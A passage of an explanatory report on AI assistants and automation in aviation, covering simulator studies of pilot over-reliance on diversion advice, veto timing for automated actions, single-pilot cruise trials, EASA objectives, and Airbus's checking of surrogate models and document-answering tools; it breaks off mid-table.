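CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* lists six aviation use cases for HAIKU, an EU research project that began in 2022. Two were cockpit assistants. One was for the startle response, the reflex that can briefly disable a pilot after a sudden shock. The other was meant to help pilots replan a route. Hentati, Dormoy and Diaz-Pineda (2024), from the research centre CATIE and the avionics maker Thales, presented the route assistant with others as work in progress.

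In *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues tested an assistant for that second problem with five pilots in an A320 simulator. After a lightning strike or a cargo shift, cockpit lights brightened and dimmed to pace the pilot's breathing, and a wristband vibrated like a slow heartbeat. The assistant also tracked the pilot's gaze and drew boxes around neglected instruments. A researcher secretly handled the startle detection, because that part of the assistant did not exist yet.

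One pilot had missed a change in speed and was glad that FOCUS pointed it out. But the eye tracker sometimes failed to register that a pilot was looking at the heading or at the deviation from the runway centreline, so red boxes stayed around instruments the pilot had already checked. Pilots found the growing number of boxes confusing. The false alerts came when pilots had the least time to deal with them, which is the kind of clumsy automation the four pilots had warned about in 2021.

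FOCUS also had a tablet page that showed what the assistant was doing and why it had switched on. One pilot watched his heart rate there at the start but stopped once the assistant became active. The other four said they didn't look at the page. Like the forgotten explanations in IPAS, this is a problem for designs that show reasons only on request, because the pilot has to remember the explanation and have time to ask for it.

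### Automation bias and undue distrust

The over-reliance in the Hamburg scenario is a form of automation bias, which researchers found in cockpits long before current AI. In 1998, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported a simulator experiment in which airline pilots received a false engine fire message while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered seeing at least one other indication of a fire that had not appeared.

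Wrong advice can leave pilots worse off than no advice. In a 2001 study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing. Some had a display that showed where the ice was, some had one that gave commands, and some had neither. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was correct. When it was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than those without, especially if the display gave commands. This fits the 2024 results, in which highlights seemed to mislead fewer pilots than recommendations did.

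Whether advice helps overall therefore depends on how often it is right. Suppose that good advice raises the share of sound choices by 5 percentage points. This figure is an assumption, because the pilots in the 2024 experiment chose well in the easy scenario even without advice. In the Hamburg scenario, sound choices fell from seven in eight to two in eight, a loss of 62.5 points. If p is the share of advice that is good, the assistant improves decisions on average only if

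5p > 62.5 × (1 − p), so p > 93%.

Based on these numbers, an assistant that was right nine times out of ten would do more harm than good. The groups were too small to establish an exact threshold, but a system may need to be more than 90% accurate to help users who are already good at the task.

Undue distrust is the opposite mistake, in which a pilot rejects advice that would have helped. The 2024 experiment could hardly detect it. In the engine failure scenario, the assistant correctly recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots who received this advice went there, but so did 14 of the 16 who received none. To measure distrust, researchers need cases in which the system is right and most unaided pilots are wrong, such as when it recommends a good airport that few crews know.

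The interviews contain hints of distrust. Eleven of the 32 pilots rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful, while 17 liked or asked for them. One pilot expected to question the computer and want to decide alone, but still try to use everything, and thought this would take "ages". Distrust of this kind slows the decision even if the pilot eventually makes the right choice.

### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

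Explanations have not reliably prevented over-reliance. Zhang and colleagues' review of earlier research found that explanations often make people, including experts, trust a system blindly. One reason is that an explanation can look like evidence of competence. Malin Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that explanations with no real content could produce about as much trust as real ones.

Explanations can help if checking them takes much less effort than solving the problem. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with mazes, where people could see at a glance that a suggested route ran into a wall. Some cockpit advice is also easy to check. If an assistant recommends Birch for its long runway, a pilot can check the length against the chart in seconds.

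The Hamburg scenario was harder because the important fact, traffic, was missing. The assistant displayed its criteria, marked where an airport barely met or failed one, and let pilots change them. This showed fairly accurately how the ranking worked, but an accurate explanation could not have included traffic, because the ranking did not use it. The experiment did not test recommendations without these explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations increased or reduced over-reliance.

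A line reading "Traffic at airport not considered" might have helped the pilots more than another reason for choosing Hanover. They had heard in the briefing that the assistant used only the data in its table, but a general warning is easy to forget an hour later. Their questions also suggest this, since only three of the 32 asked why the assistant had recommended an airport, while 17 asked what its information included, such as whether the fuel figure counted the final reserve or whether the stopping margin allowed for the technical failure.

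Designers can also change when the advice appears. In other fields, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to make an initial choice before seeing it, although they disliked the procedure. Several pilots in the 2024 experiment suggested doing this in the cockpit. One compared it to the good crew practice of a captain not naming a preferred airport, so that the first officer can think independently. The delay would be acceptable after an airport closure, but not when there is smoke in the cabin.

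### What small groups and simulators leave open

With eight pilots in a group, percentages are very imprecise. Six out of eight is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 93%. For one out of eight, it runs from 2% to 47%. A small study that finds no mistakes can't rule out rare ones, as with Airbus's 30 automatic landings. If none of 18 pilots misread a display, the true misreading rate could be as high as 15%.

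The samples also included few captains, who have the final say on board. Two of the 32 pilots in the 2024 experiment were captains, as were three of the 18 in Ternus's study. Most of the pilots were first officers in their thirties who flew for German airlines. A captain with 15,000 flight hours might think of the traffic at Hanover more readily, or might be less willing to accept good advice.

Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, as the test pilots in Airbus's trials did, so they probably check advice more carefully than usual. In the 2024 experiment, each pilot faced three emergencies in about 90 minutes, whereas an airline pilot may go years between diversions. Over-reliance seems most likely to develop after pilots have used an assistant for months and found it right every time, and no pilot in these studies had done that. Some of Ternus's pilots said their trust in the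 system would depend largely on experience.

The pilots in the 2024 experiment worked alone, although airliners have two. A second pilot might have asked about traffic, or looked at the same tablet and agreed. In one DLR study, researchers noticed that joint decision-making seemed to improve when two pilots used IPAS together. Würfel and Flemisch describe this as a chance observation that still needs a structured test.

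## Who has the final decision in flight

Pilots in the diversion experiments made every decision themselves. A system with more authority might give a pilot 30 seconds to cancel a turn, or land the aircraft itself if both pilots are unconscious. A pilot has the final decision over such a system only if they have enough time, enough information and a control that works.

### Four ways to divide a decision

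The table uses the earlier example of an aircraft that could divert to Birch or Alder after a hydraulic failure.

| The system | Example | What the pilot must know | Time available | How override works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Lists runways and weather at nearby airports | How old and how complete the data are | As long as the decision itself allows | The pilot ignores the list |
| Recommends | Suggests Birch | Why Birch comes first, and what the ranking leaves out | Until fuel or distance rules an airport out | The pilot chooses another airport |
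| Acts unless vetoed | Turns towards Birch in 30 seconds | What will happen, when, and what the aircraft will do after a veto | The countdown | The pilot cancels the turn, or reverses it later |
| Acts alone | Diverts and lands because no pilot responds | For a pilot who recovers: what the system is doing and how to take over | None beforehand | A pilot takes control, if one is able to |

These arrangements correspond roughly to EASA's Levels 1A, 1B, 2A and 3. Conventional Airbus software already uses the last two. The A350 can start an emergency descent if the crew don't respond to a loss of cabin pressure, and the flight envelope protections act without the pilot's approval.

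The biggest change comes when the system goes from recommending an action to taking it unless the pilot vetoes it. If the pilot doesn't respond, the aircraft then turns when the countdown ends instead of staying on its route. The system can't detect whether a silent pilot agrees, is busy on the radio or never saw the message.

### Cross-checks and counterarguments

Objective HF-04 in Issue 02 says the system should be able to ask the end user to cross-check its decisions when procedures require someone to validate them. EASA bases this on the practice of having a second person check certain actions before the first carries them out. For example, before one pilot shuts down an engine, the other confirms that the first has a hand on the correct engine's switch. The check catches mistakes and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing.

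EASA suggests that the system meet HF-04 by giving the pilot time to intervene, based on how much there is to read and how critical the action is. The system should also use a suitable channel, such as a visual message or a vibration when the pilot is listening to the radio.

The objective doesn't specify what happens if the pilot gives no answer. It refers to a request for validation, which suggests that the system waits for approval. The suggested means of compliance mention a chance to "double check or veto", which could let the system proceed without approval. The right default depends on the action. The system should wait for approval before shutting down an engine, because the crew may not be able to restart it, but it should begin an emergency descent if the pilot doesn't answer, because the pilot may be losing consciousness.

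Under HF-05, the system should recognise when the crew has a poor plan for a complex situation in normal operations, and propose a better one, with reasons. EASA is concerned about cognitive tunnelling, in which a person under stress fixes on one solution and stops considering others. The system would predict the result of the crew's plan and compare it with an alternative on measures such as time, workload and distance. The crew could accept or reject the alternative, and the system would have to "process and act upon" a rejection.

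Suppose the crew choose Alder, and the system proposes Birch because its runway is longer. The crew reject the proposal because a passenger's condition is worsening. The system should then help them land at Alder, and raise Birch again only if something changes, such as rain on Alder's runway. Repeating the proposal every minute would wear the crew down, but HF-05 sets no limit on repetition. HF-06, a related objective for failures and other abnormal situations, also requires the system to take account of the crew's arguments, so they could tell it about the passenger.

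HF-05 creates a risk that EASA doesn't address in the objective. The system evaluates a plan by its own criteria, which may leave out the fact that matters, as they left out traffic in the Hamburg experiment. If that assistant had also argued with pilots who rejected Hanover, it might have talked some of them out of a sound decision.

### When a veto exists only on paper

A pilot can use a veto only if

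time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until the action takes effect.

The times below are illustrative, for a pilot who sees that the aircraft is about to turn towards Birch.

| Step | Pilot watching the display | Pilot talking on the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the message | 2 s | 14 s |
| Understand it | 8 s | 10 s |
| Decide | 10 s | 13 s |
| Press "cancel" | 2 s | 3 s |
| **Total** | **22 s** | **40 s** |
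| With a 10-second countdown | 12 s too late | 30 s too late |
| With a 30-second countdown | 8 s to spare | 10 s too late |
| With a 60-second countdown | 38 s to spare | 20 s to spare |

With a 10-second countdown, neither pilot has a real veto, although the manual could truthfully state that the pilot can cancel any turn. A pilot could press the button in time by reflex, but would be guessing because they hadn't yet understood the message.

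The countdown also has to allow for pilots who are slower than average. If total times are normally distributed around 22 seconds with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, about 9% of pilots would miss a 30-second deadline. Reducing that to 1 in 1,000 would require a countdown of about 41 seconds. Real response times tend to include a few very slow ones, so the countdown should probably be longer still. A longer countdown does little harm in cruise, because an aircraft at 450 knots flies only 7.5 nautical miles in a minute.

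At 60 metres above the runway, the crew have 16 seconds left, which is less than the attentive pilot in the example needs. Pilots can still break off an automatic landing in a few seconds because they already know what they must see by a certain height and which control to use if they don't see it. Pilots could veto a landing aid in the same way, but only for problems they have trained to recognise.

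A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves no time for a veto. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) cites FAA figures showing that a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness at 35,000 feet. A 22-second countdown could use up all of that time. It is safer for the aircraft to descend at once and let the pilot stop the descent later, since a false alarm usually wastes fuel and causes some disruption to traffic.

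A long countdown can also be useless if the pilot has no independent way to judge the action. For example, a pilot who checks the choice of Birch against the system's own table will find that the two match.

### DragonFly and a crew that can't respond

DragonFly's emergency diversion is meant for flights on which nobody on board is able to veto the aircraft's decisions. In Airbus's tests of simulated crew incapacitation, the aircraft generated a new route that took account of restricted airspace, terrain and weather, and it could communicate with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. Together with automatic landing, these functions would cover the rest of the flight.

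If both pilots are incapacitated, the argument for such a system is very strong, because the aircraft would otherwise fly on until its fuel ran out. Even a mediocre choice of airport would be an improvement. But it is hard to establish that neither pilot can fly. A system could display a message and take over if no pilot responds, like the devices on trains that check whether the driver is alert. The message would test the pilots and let them veto the takeover, but a healthy pilot who missed it would lose control of the aircraft to the system.

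Override is harder to design. A pilot who recovers must be able to take back control, but the final report by Rutten and colleagues warns that an incapacitated pilot must not interfere with the controls. A pilot short of oxygen can be conscious and confident but badly confused. Requiring two separate actions to cancel the diversion would prevent a pilot slumped over the sidestick from cancelling it, but might not stop a confused one.

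In 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew an A320 into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. An automated system could have prevented this only if it were able to reject the pilot's commands, but such a system could also reject a captain's commands when the captain was right. Airbus has not explained in its public descriptions of DragonFly how a crew would cancel a diversion or who else could.

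In December 2025, Garmin's Autoland, a simpler, conventional emergency system for small aircraft, activated automatically and landed a Beechcraft King Air in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure. The operator said both pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system on while they monitored it. They had a real veto because they could have disconnected it at any point in the descent and had several minutes to decide.

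DragonFly is much further from service. Dubois suggests in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that it may remain a research project for some years because regulators have not supported operations with fewer pilots.

### One pilot alone in cruise

Those operations include extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other sleeps. EU rules currently require two pilots for any jet airliner. One may already nap in the cockpit seat for up to 45 minutes, and then has 20 minutes to wake up properly. An eMCO rest would last two hours or more, probably away from the controls.

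Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for approval of the concept between 2019 and 2022. Andrea Boiardi, an EASA manager, named the A350 as a suitable aircraft because its safety equipment exceeds the minimum standard, according to AviTrader. Airbus argued that crews could organise their time in the cockpit better during cruise. The concept would also appeal to airlines because it could reduce crews on long flights, which now carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting. Boiardi said that two might eventually be enough, according to Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023). An opinion article, Diario Libre's *El empuje por automatizar los aviones para eliminar las posiciones de pilotos*, puts the possible saving for a long-haul airline at 2% to 3% of total costs.

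EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, with DLR among its partners, to study whether extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. The researchers reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then compared one pilot with two in about two dozen situations, from radio calls to fires. Their final report identifies five main problems.

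| Problem | Evidence | Effect on the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation | In an older experiment, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation | No available sensor system detects it as well as a second pilot |
| Fatigue | 80% of crews in an A320 simulator reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep | The only person with a veto may miss the message |
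| Sleep inertia, or grogginess after waking | It can last up to 35 minutes | The second pilot can't safely help at once |
| Cross-checks | A lone pilot in an A350 simulator chose a closed airport | The researchers found no full replacement for a second pilot's check |
| Physical needs | Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits | The lone pilot may have to leave the controls |

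Cabin crew could check on the pilot, perhaps every 15 minutes. If the pilot became incapacitated at a random moment between visits, the next visit would come 7.5 minutes later on average, which is five times as long as a colleague takes to notice. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

Suppose the lone pilot loses consciousness and a monitor detects it in 90 seconds. If the other pilot then needs 15 minutes to wake up fully, nobody is fit to make a decision for 16.5 minutes, and the aircraft flies about 124 nautical miles in that time. The autopilot can easily manage the flight in quiet cruise, but if a system fails during those minutes, the automation has the final decision, even if nobody intended to give it that authority.

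### What happened in the A350 simulator

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports tests of nine crews in Munich in September 2024. In each crew, the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone. The two scenarios were a passenger's worsening illness and the loss of two hydraulic systems. The lone pilot could call the captain back at any time, but for the first 15 minutes after the call the captain was not supposed to touch anything or take part in decisions.

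On the flight with the sick passenger, four pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin. The other five waited for the fourth, in which a doctor asked for an immediate diversion. One of these five had headed for Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. The crew found the mistake only when the captain returned and they reviewed the decision together. This supports a cross-check in which the pilot has to explain the plan. Rutten and colleagues suggest that a lone pilot explain it aloud to a rubber duck. An AI-based system could ask for the pilot's reasons before giving its own.

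After the hydraulic failures, three lone pilots rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed because this triggered another warning. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, although the reversers still worked. These calculations ruled out every nearby runway, so the crews chose to fly about an hour further to London, despite an ECAM instruction to land as soon as possible. Rutten and colleagues couldn't determine whether the omission was deliberate. A system that met HF-06 could have asked the crews about it, and they could have answered that they wanted the extra margin.

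The captains often broke the 15-minute rule, five of them in the first scenario and six in the second. The rule is hard to follow for a captain who is responsible for the flight and can see a colleague struggling. It also frustrated the pilots who had to wait. One senior first officer said that a diversion was not a first officer's decision, but that 15 minutes was a long time to delay it.

Some results were favorable to Airbus. Most pilots found the medical emergency manageable, and several said the hydraulic failure was easy to handle on an A350 but would have been much harder on an older aircraft. However, the "resting" captains had been awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar and returned within a few minutes, so the trials didn't test sleep inertia, one of the concept's main problems. The trials also included no runs with two pilots throughout, so they can't show how many of the mistakes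 came from flying alone.

The pilots also worried about waking a captain unnecessarily. The pressure to let the captain rest would grow if airlines used eMCO to fly longer routes with two pilots, because cutting a rest short could then leave the crew without enough permitted duty time to reach the destination. The final report assumes that duty limits won't change and therefore predicts little economic benefit. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the simulator report, which defines eMCO as a way to extend flight time through rest on board.

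### EASA's answer

The study concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than finding that eMCO is unsafe. The researchers lacked details of the systems manufacturers were developing, and EASA points out that they used the current cockpit design as their reference. But the manufacturer has to show that a new kind of operation is safe, so the result is enough to stop approval for now.

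EASA will now concentrate on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots, including functions that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, which it calls a "smart cockpit". It would consider smaller crews only after these functions had proved their benefit in normal service. In January 2025, before the study came out, EASA had already moved its target for a decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

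This order makes sense because, with two pilots in the cockpit, engineers can compare an incapacitation monitor with the other pilot's judgement, and a false alarm does little harm. But success with two pilots wouldn't prove that the monitor would work with one, since it might work well partly because the other pilot catches what it misses.

### Authority and accountability

Under the international rules of the air, which also form part of EU law, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and is responsible for its operation, whether or not at the controls. The captain can hand over the conduct of the flight to a qualified colleague while resting. On today's long flights, two pilots usually remain in charge while the captain sleeps. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), only one would remain, and an AI-based system might provide the only cross-check.

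Pilots' associations argue that accountability must come with matching authority. In 2025, the ECA and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) set out a joint position in ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. As long as pilots answer for the outcome of a decision made with AI, they must have a corresponding degree of control, understanding and authority. The associations draw several rules from this:

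- An AI-based system should offer options and never a single fixed outcome.
- It should show how it selected them and how confident it is.
- The pilot chooses an option, or none, and starts any action.
- The pilot can override any automation that uses the AI's output.

The principle that accountability should match authority is sound, and the veto example shows one way to apply it. The pilot on the radio needed 40 seconds and got 30, so it would be unfair to hold that pilot responsible for the turn. But the rules go further than the principle requires. If a pilot had to start every action, an AI-based system could never begin an emergency descent or land an aircraft with an unconscious crew. Accountability can also still match authority if both move to the company that designed or operates the system.

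ECA and IFALPA object that sharing decisions would blur liability, and that pilots might then act to protect themselves. This fear is reasonable because if a crew reject Birch and run off the end of Alder's runway, investigators will find a record of the system's warning, while a crew who accept a bad recommendation can at least cite the system's advice. Pilots who think this way will accept more advice than they should, which adds to automation bias. The associations also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what the pilot saw, which would help to show whether a rejection was reasonable at the time.

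The associations want eye tracking and heart-rate monitoring to be voluntary for pilots because the data are so personal. This position is harder to reconcile with eMCO, since a lone pilot who switched off the incapacitation monitor would remove one of the flight's main safeguards. The associations oppose eMCO, so the conflict is mostly a problem for its supporters.

Airbus has said since the ATTOL tests that pilots will remain at the heart of operations, and it presents automation as a way to free them for larger decisions. This doesn't settle who is responsible for an automatic action. The law already divides some of the liability. Airlines owe passengers compensation under the Montreal Convention, and the EU's 2024 directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product. Neither the convention nor the directive changes the duties of the pilot in command.

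EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human role is realistic in abnormal situations and who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. EASA leaves the question of responsibility open. It will be hardest to answer at Level 3, where EASA says the end user may be remote or absent. A person who had no chance to intervene can't reasonably be held responsible, so the manufacturer and the operator would have to accept responsibility before the flight.

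## How Airbus engineers use and check AI outputs

Airbus uses AI for tasks such as approximating physics simulations, searching technical documents and predicting component failures. Engineers on the ground usually have hours or days to check an AI output, and somebody has to sign for the result. An error can still reach an aircraft, for example through a panel that is too thin or a maintenance step that leaves out a seal.

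### Who signs, and when a tool needs qualification

Airbus designs aircraft as an approved design organisation under EU rules. An engineer who has to show that a fuselage panel is strong enough puts the analysis in a compliance document. A verification engineer who did not create the data then checks and signs the document, and Airbus declares to EASA that the design complies.

Airlines use approved maintenance organisations, whose certifying staff sign a release before the aircraft flies again. By signing, they certify that the mechanics did the ordered work properly and followed current instructions. For critical tasks, such as work on the flight controls, the organisation also needs a way to catch errors, usually an inspection by a second qualified person.

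These signatures cover the design or the work, not the AI tool behind it. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA set out the principle that a tool may not need qualification, which means showing that it can be trusted, if people fully and independently verify its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper isn't binding, but DO-178C has long had a similar rule for software development tools.

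Whether a tool needs qualification depends on how people use it. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in AIRBUS* (Redon, 2021) ranks AI uses by how critical they are, from searching engineering documents at the bottom to assisting pilots at the top. A search tool is harmless if the engineer reads the document it finds, but it becomes part of a safety-related task if the engineer copies a torque value from the search result without opening the document.

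| Output | What the engineer sees | Source or error estimate | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation approximation | A predicted strength, stress or fatigue life | An error band, if the developers have measured one | The stress engineer and a verification engineer |
| Draft of a manual or work card | Text to edit | Citations, if the tool supplies them | Staff who approve the document, then certifying staff for the work |
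| Answer on a specification | The effect of a design choice, and whether it meets the requirements | The requirement itself, if the tool links to it | The engineer responsible for the specification |
| Inspection image | A photograph or scan with suspect areas marked | Sometimes a score for each mark | The inspector |
| Skywise alert | A predicted fault and its probable cause | Links to technical documents, but no published error rate | Certifying staff, after any maintenance work |

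### Fast approximations of simulations

Engineers normally check whether a panel will buckle by dividing it into small elements and having a computer solve the equations for all of them. A surrogate model, trained on many such results, can estimate the answer for a new panel almost at once. Catherine Jestin, Airbus's head of digital, said in OKdiario's *Catherine Jestin (Airbus)* (2026) that engineers designing wings for the next generation of aircraft can run far more simulations than they could two years ago. They can therefore compare more designs but also have more results to check.

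Airbus has used surrogates for at least a decade. *GTApprox* (2016) describes one for the composite panels of the A350 XWB, trained on 200,000 examples. It predicted the reserve factor, which is the load a panel can carry divided by the load it must carry, so a panel with a value below 1 is too weak. The surrogate met its target of less than 5% error in at least 95% of cases with a reserve factor near 1, and Airbus used it for the first sizing of the panels.

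*Towards certification* (2024) presents a newer network that takes 26 inputs, including the loads on a section of fuselage, and predicts reserve factors for six kinds of failure. Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues developed it in connection with an Airbus working group on validating surrogates. They point out that the amount of data needed to cover all the inputs grows exponentially with their number. With just two values for each input, there are already 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations. Any realistic training set therefore has gaps, and an engineer needs to know when a new panel falls into one.

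Some surrogate models estimate their own uncertainty. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a model trained on the airflow around fastback cars gave higher uncertainty estimates for notchbacks and estates, especially around the rear of the car, where the shapes differ. An engineer could use a map of this uncertainty to decide which designs need a full simulation, provided that the estimates are calibrated. The result is encouraging, but an aircraft wing may differ from the training data in ways that are harder to see than a change in the shape of a car's rear.

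Engineers can also divide the calculation into steps that people can check. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) describes a surrogate model, developed with Airbus Defence & Space, that predicts fatigue life at 38 places on the wing of a tactical aircraft. The model first predicts the stress at each place from flight data such as speed and altitude, then the damage, then the number of flights before a detectable crack starts. A single network for the whole calculation learned poorly and was harder to interpret. With separate steps, an engineer who doubts the predicted life can check whether the predicted stress was already wrong.

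The usual rule for fatigue damage is

damage = flights flown ÷ flights to failure,

with failure at 1. If the surrogate predicts a life of 10,000 flights and the aircraft has flown 4,000, the damage is 0.4. If the real life is 8,000 flights, the damage is already 0.5, and a crack could start 2,000 flights earlier than predicted. Ladrón and colleagues used this rule to calculate the reference values for the surrogate, so close agreement with them shows only that the surrogate reproduces the conventional method. It would also reproduce that method's errors. They present the surrogate as a complement to conventional simulation, which seems right.

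A different approach is to allow errors only in the safe direction. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) describes a network that replaces a slow simulation of an aircraft system and never gives a result below the simulation's. The aircraft takes an action only if the result is below a threshold, so overestimates make it act less often than it could, but it still acts only when that is safe. For panels, the equivalent would be a surrogate that never overestimates strength, which would add some unnecessary weight.

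### A panel near its limit

Suppose a surrogate has the accuracy that the A350 developers aimed for, with 95% of its predictions within 5% of the full simulation. For those predictions, the reserve factor from the full simulation lies between

predicted value ÷ 1.05 and predicted value ÷ 0.95.

The three panels below are illustrative.

| Panel | Predicted reserve factor | Range | What the engineer should do |
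|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.12 | 1.07 to 1.18 | Accept it for now |
| B | 1.03 | 0.98 to 1.08 | Run the full simulation |
| C | 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.98 | Strengthen the panel |

An engineer who saw only "1.03" would pass panel B. The error band shows that any prediction between 0.95 and 1.05 does not settle whether a panel passes. The verification engineer can check that the inputs are correct, that the panel resembles those in the training data, and that somebody ran the full simulation for B.

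The panels that nobody simulates are harder to check. Suppose the surrogate clears 2,000 panels with predictions just above 1.05. About 5% of the predictions fall outside the band, and if half of those are too high, around 50 panels are below 1. There would be fewer if most predictions were well above 1.05. The verification engineer could have a random sample of 100 cleared panels simulated, but even if all 100 passed, up to about 3% of the rest, or about 60 panels, could still be too weak.

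Searching for the lightest design makes this worse, because the search favours panels whose strength the surrogate overestimates. Suppose the software compares 1,000 designs that all have a real reserve factor of 0.98, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The standard deviation is about 2.55%, and the largest of 1,000 errors is typically about 3.24 standard deviations, so the best-looking design gets a prediction of about

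0.98 × (1 + 3.24 × 0.0255) ≈ 1.06.

It would pass the 1.05 threshold even though every design is too weak. The effect would probably be smaller in practice because similar designs tend to have similar errors. Still, an error band measured on randomly chosen panels is too optimistic for panels that an optimiser has picked.

None of this has to be dangerous in early sizing. If engineers later run the full simulation on every panel in the final design, under every load that matters, they have verified the surrogate's output, and the surrogate may not need qualification under EASA's principle. But if they use the surrogate to decide which loads to simulate, they rely on it for all the loads they leave out, even though every number in the compliance document comes from the conventional tool. A verification engineer who reads only that document could easily miss that reliance.

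### Answers and drafts from technical documents

By May 2024, Airbus had identified 600 possible uses of generative AI (Airbus, 2024). One was a chatbot for the instructions for building an aircraft. A worker could ask it which torque spanner to use for an operation instead of going through many pages on a tablet. Airbus expected wide deployment to take time in some areas, partly because of aviation rules.

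Slides by Airbus's Henrik Weimer show how the range of uses had grown by late 2025. Weimer (2025), in *Transforming Product Development with AI*, lists four assistants:

- One helps to answer airlines' questions about aircraft in service and shows how past reports relate to one another.
- One searches documentation on the airframe.
- One helps staff write and change structural repair manuals.
- One answers questions about seat specifications, including what a design choice would affect and whether it meets the requirements.

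Jestin told OKdiario that an agent now finds the past cases most similar to an airline's question, along with the solutions Airbus gave at the time. It has cut the time between question and answer by 30%. An engineer can compare the old case with the new one, which is a much better basis for checking than an answer alone. But a crack in the same place on two aircraft may need different repairs if one has a thicker skin, so a faster answer is only an improvement if the engineer still looks for such differences.

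Weimer names hallucination, in which a language model produces a plausible but false statement, as one of the challenges. The proposed remedies are system designs that prevent it and training that helps staff recognise it. A false torque value may be hard to recognise because it looks just like a correct one.

The most common design that reduces hallucination has the model answer from documents that a search has found. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, built such a system for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft:

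1. The software stores a numerical description of every page, based on an image of it, so that diagrams and tables count as well as text.
2. A technician asks a question, and the software finds the five pages that match it best.
3. A language model reads those pages and writes an answer.

The search took about 12 seconds and the answer another 5. The right page was among the five search results for 93.37% of 400 test questions, so the model had to answer about one question in 15 without it. The questions may have been easier than real ones because another language model wrote them after reading the manual, although experts reviewed them. A technician who asks about a "spacer" that the manual calls a "washer" may get worse results.

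Ha and colleagues also report that the answers were on average 87.20% similar in meaning to the correct ones. This is a poor measure of safety because "tighten to 52 N·m" is very similar to "tighten to 25 N·m" but could break a bolt. Heat maps show which parts of a page matched the question. This can help a technician find the right paragraph, but it doesn't show whether the model interpreted the paragraph correctly.

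The case for such tools is still good, because without them technicians often don't read the manual. Studies that Ha and colleagues cite found that technicians spend 20% to 40% of their time looking for information. For one connector in the A320's anti-skid system, they needed 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents.

A source link can also be weaker evidence than it looks. HaGen, a tool that drafts hazard scenarios, links each one to the most similar incident reports. According to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, these reports come from a set held back from the model, so the link shows that something similar has happened but doesn't show where the scenario came from. In the best basic version of HaGen, 5% to 25% of the outputs were invalid, depending on the type of outcome. Conventional software can detect most of these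 because they have missing fields or values that aren't allowed. An analyst has to find the scenarios that are valid in form but make no sense.

### A maintenance step with a citation

Suppose an airline's planning engineer uses a language model to draft a work card, the sheet that a mechanic follows, for replacing a hydraulic pump. EU rules require a work card to copy the approved instructions accurately or refer to them precisely. The draft reads:

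*Install the pump and tighten the four bolts to 25 N·m. Source: maintenance manual, pump installation, page 405.*

The reviewer opens page 405 and finds the four bolts and the 25 N·m value. The table shows how much that check can reveal. The manual and the errors are illustrative.

| Possible error | Would opening page 405 reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The draft has the wrong torque | Yes |
| Page 405 applies to a different version of the pump | Only if the reviewer compares part numbers |
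| The draft leaves out a new seal, which is on page 404 | No |
| The manual has a newer revision with a different torque | Not if the link opens an old copy |
| Another section requires a leak test afterwards | No |

A citation helps the reviewer check what the draft contains, but not what it leaves out. To find the missing seal, the reviewer has to look for each step of the manual's procedure in the draft. Conventional software could list the manual's steps that have no match in the draft. For a short procedure, though, it may be simpler to give the mechanic the manual page instead of the language model's version.

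The mechanic and the certifying staff provide further checks, but they work from the same card. A mechanic who knows the pump will probably ask about the seal, but one who doesn't may complete every step correctly, and the person who signs the release may compare the work with the card and find no fault.

An error in the repair manual is more serious, because it reaches every airline that uses the manual. Certifying staff check the work against the approved instructions, so work that follows a wrong instruction exactly will pass. Someone at Airbus has to catch the error by comparing the draft with the engineering data. Under EU rules, the person verifying compliance should not be the person who created the data, but if both ask the same AI assistant which repairs are allowed, they may get the same wrong answer.

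### When most drafts are right

Better drafts can lead to more errors in the finished documents. The following figures are illustrative.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Written by people, careful review | Written by AI, careful review | Written by AI, hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
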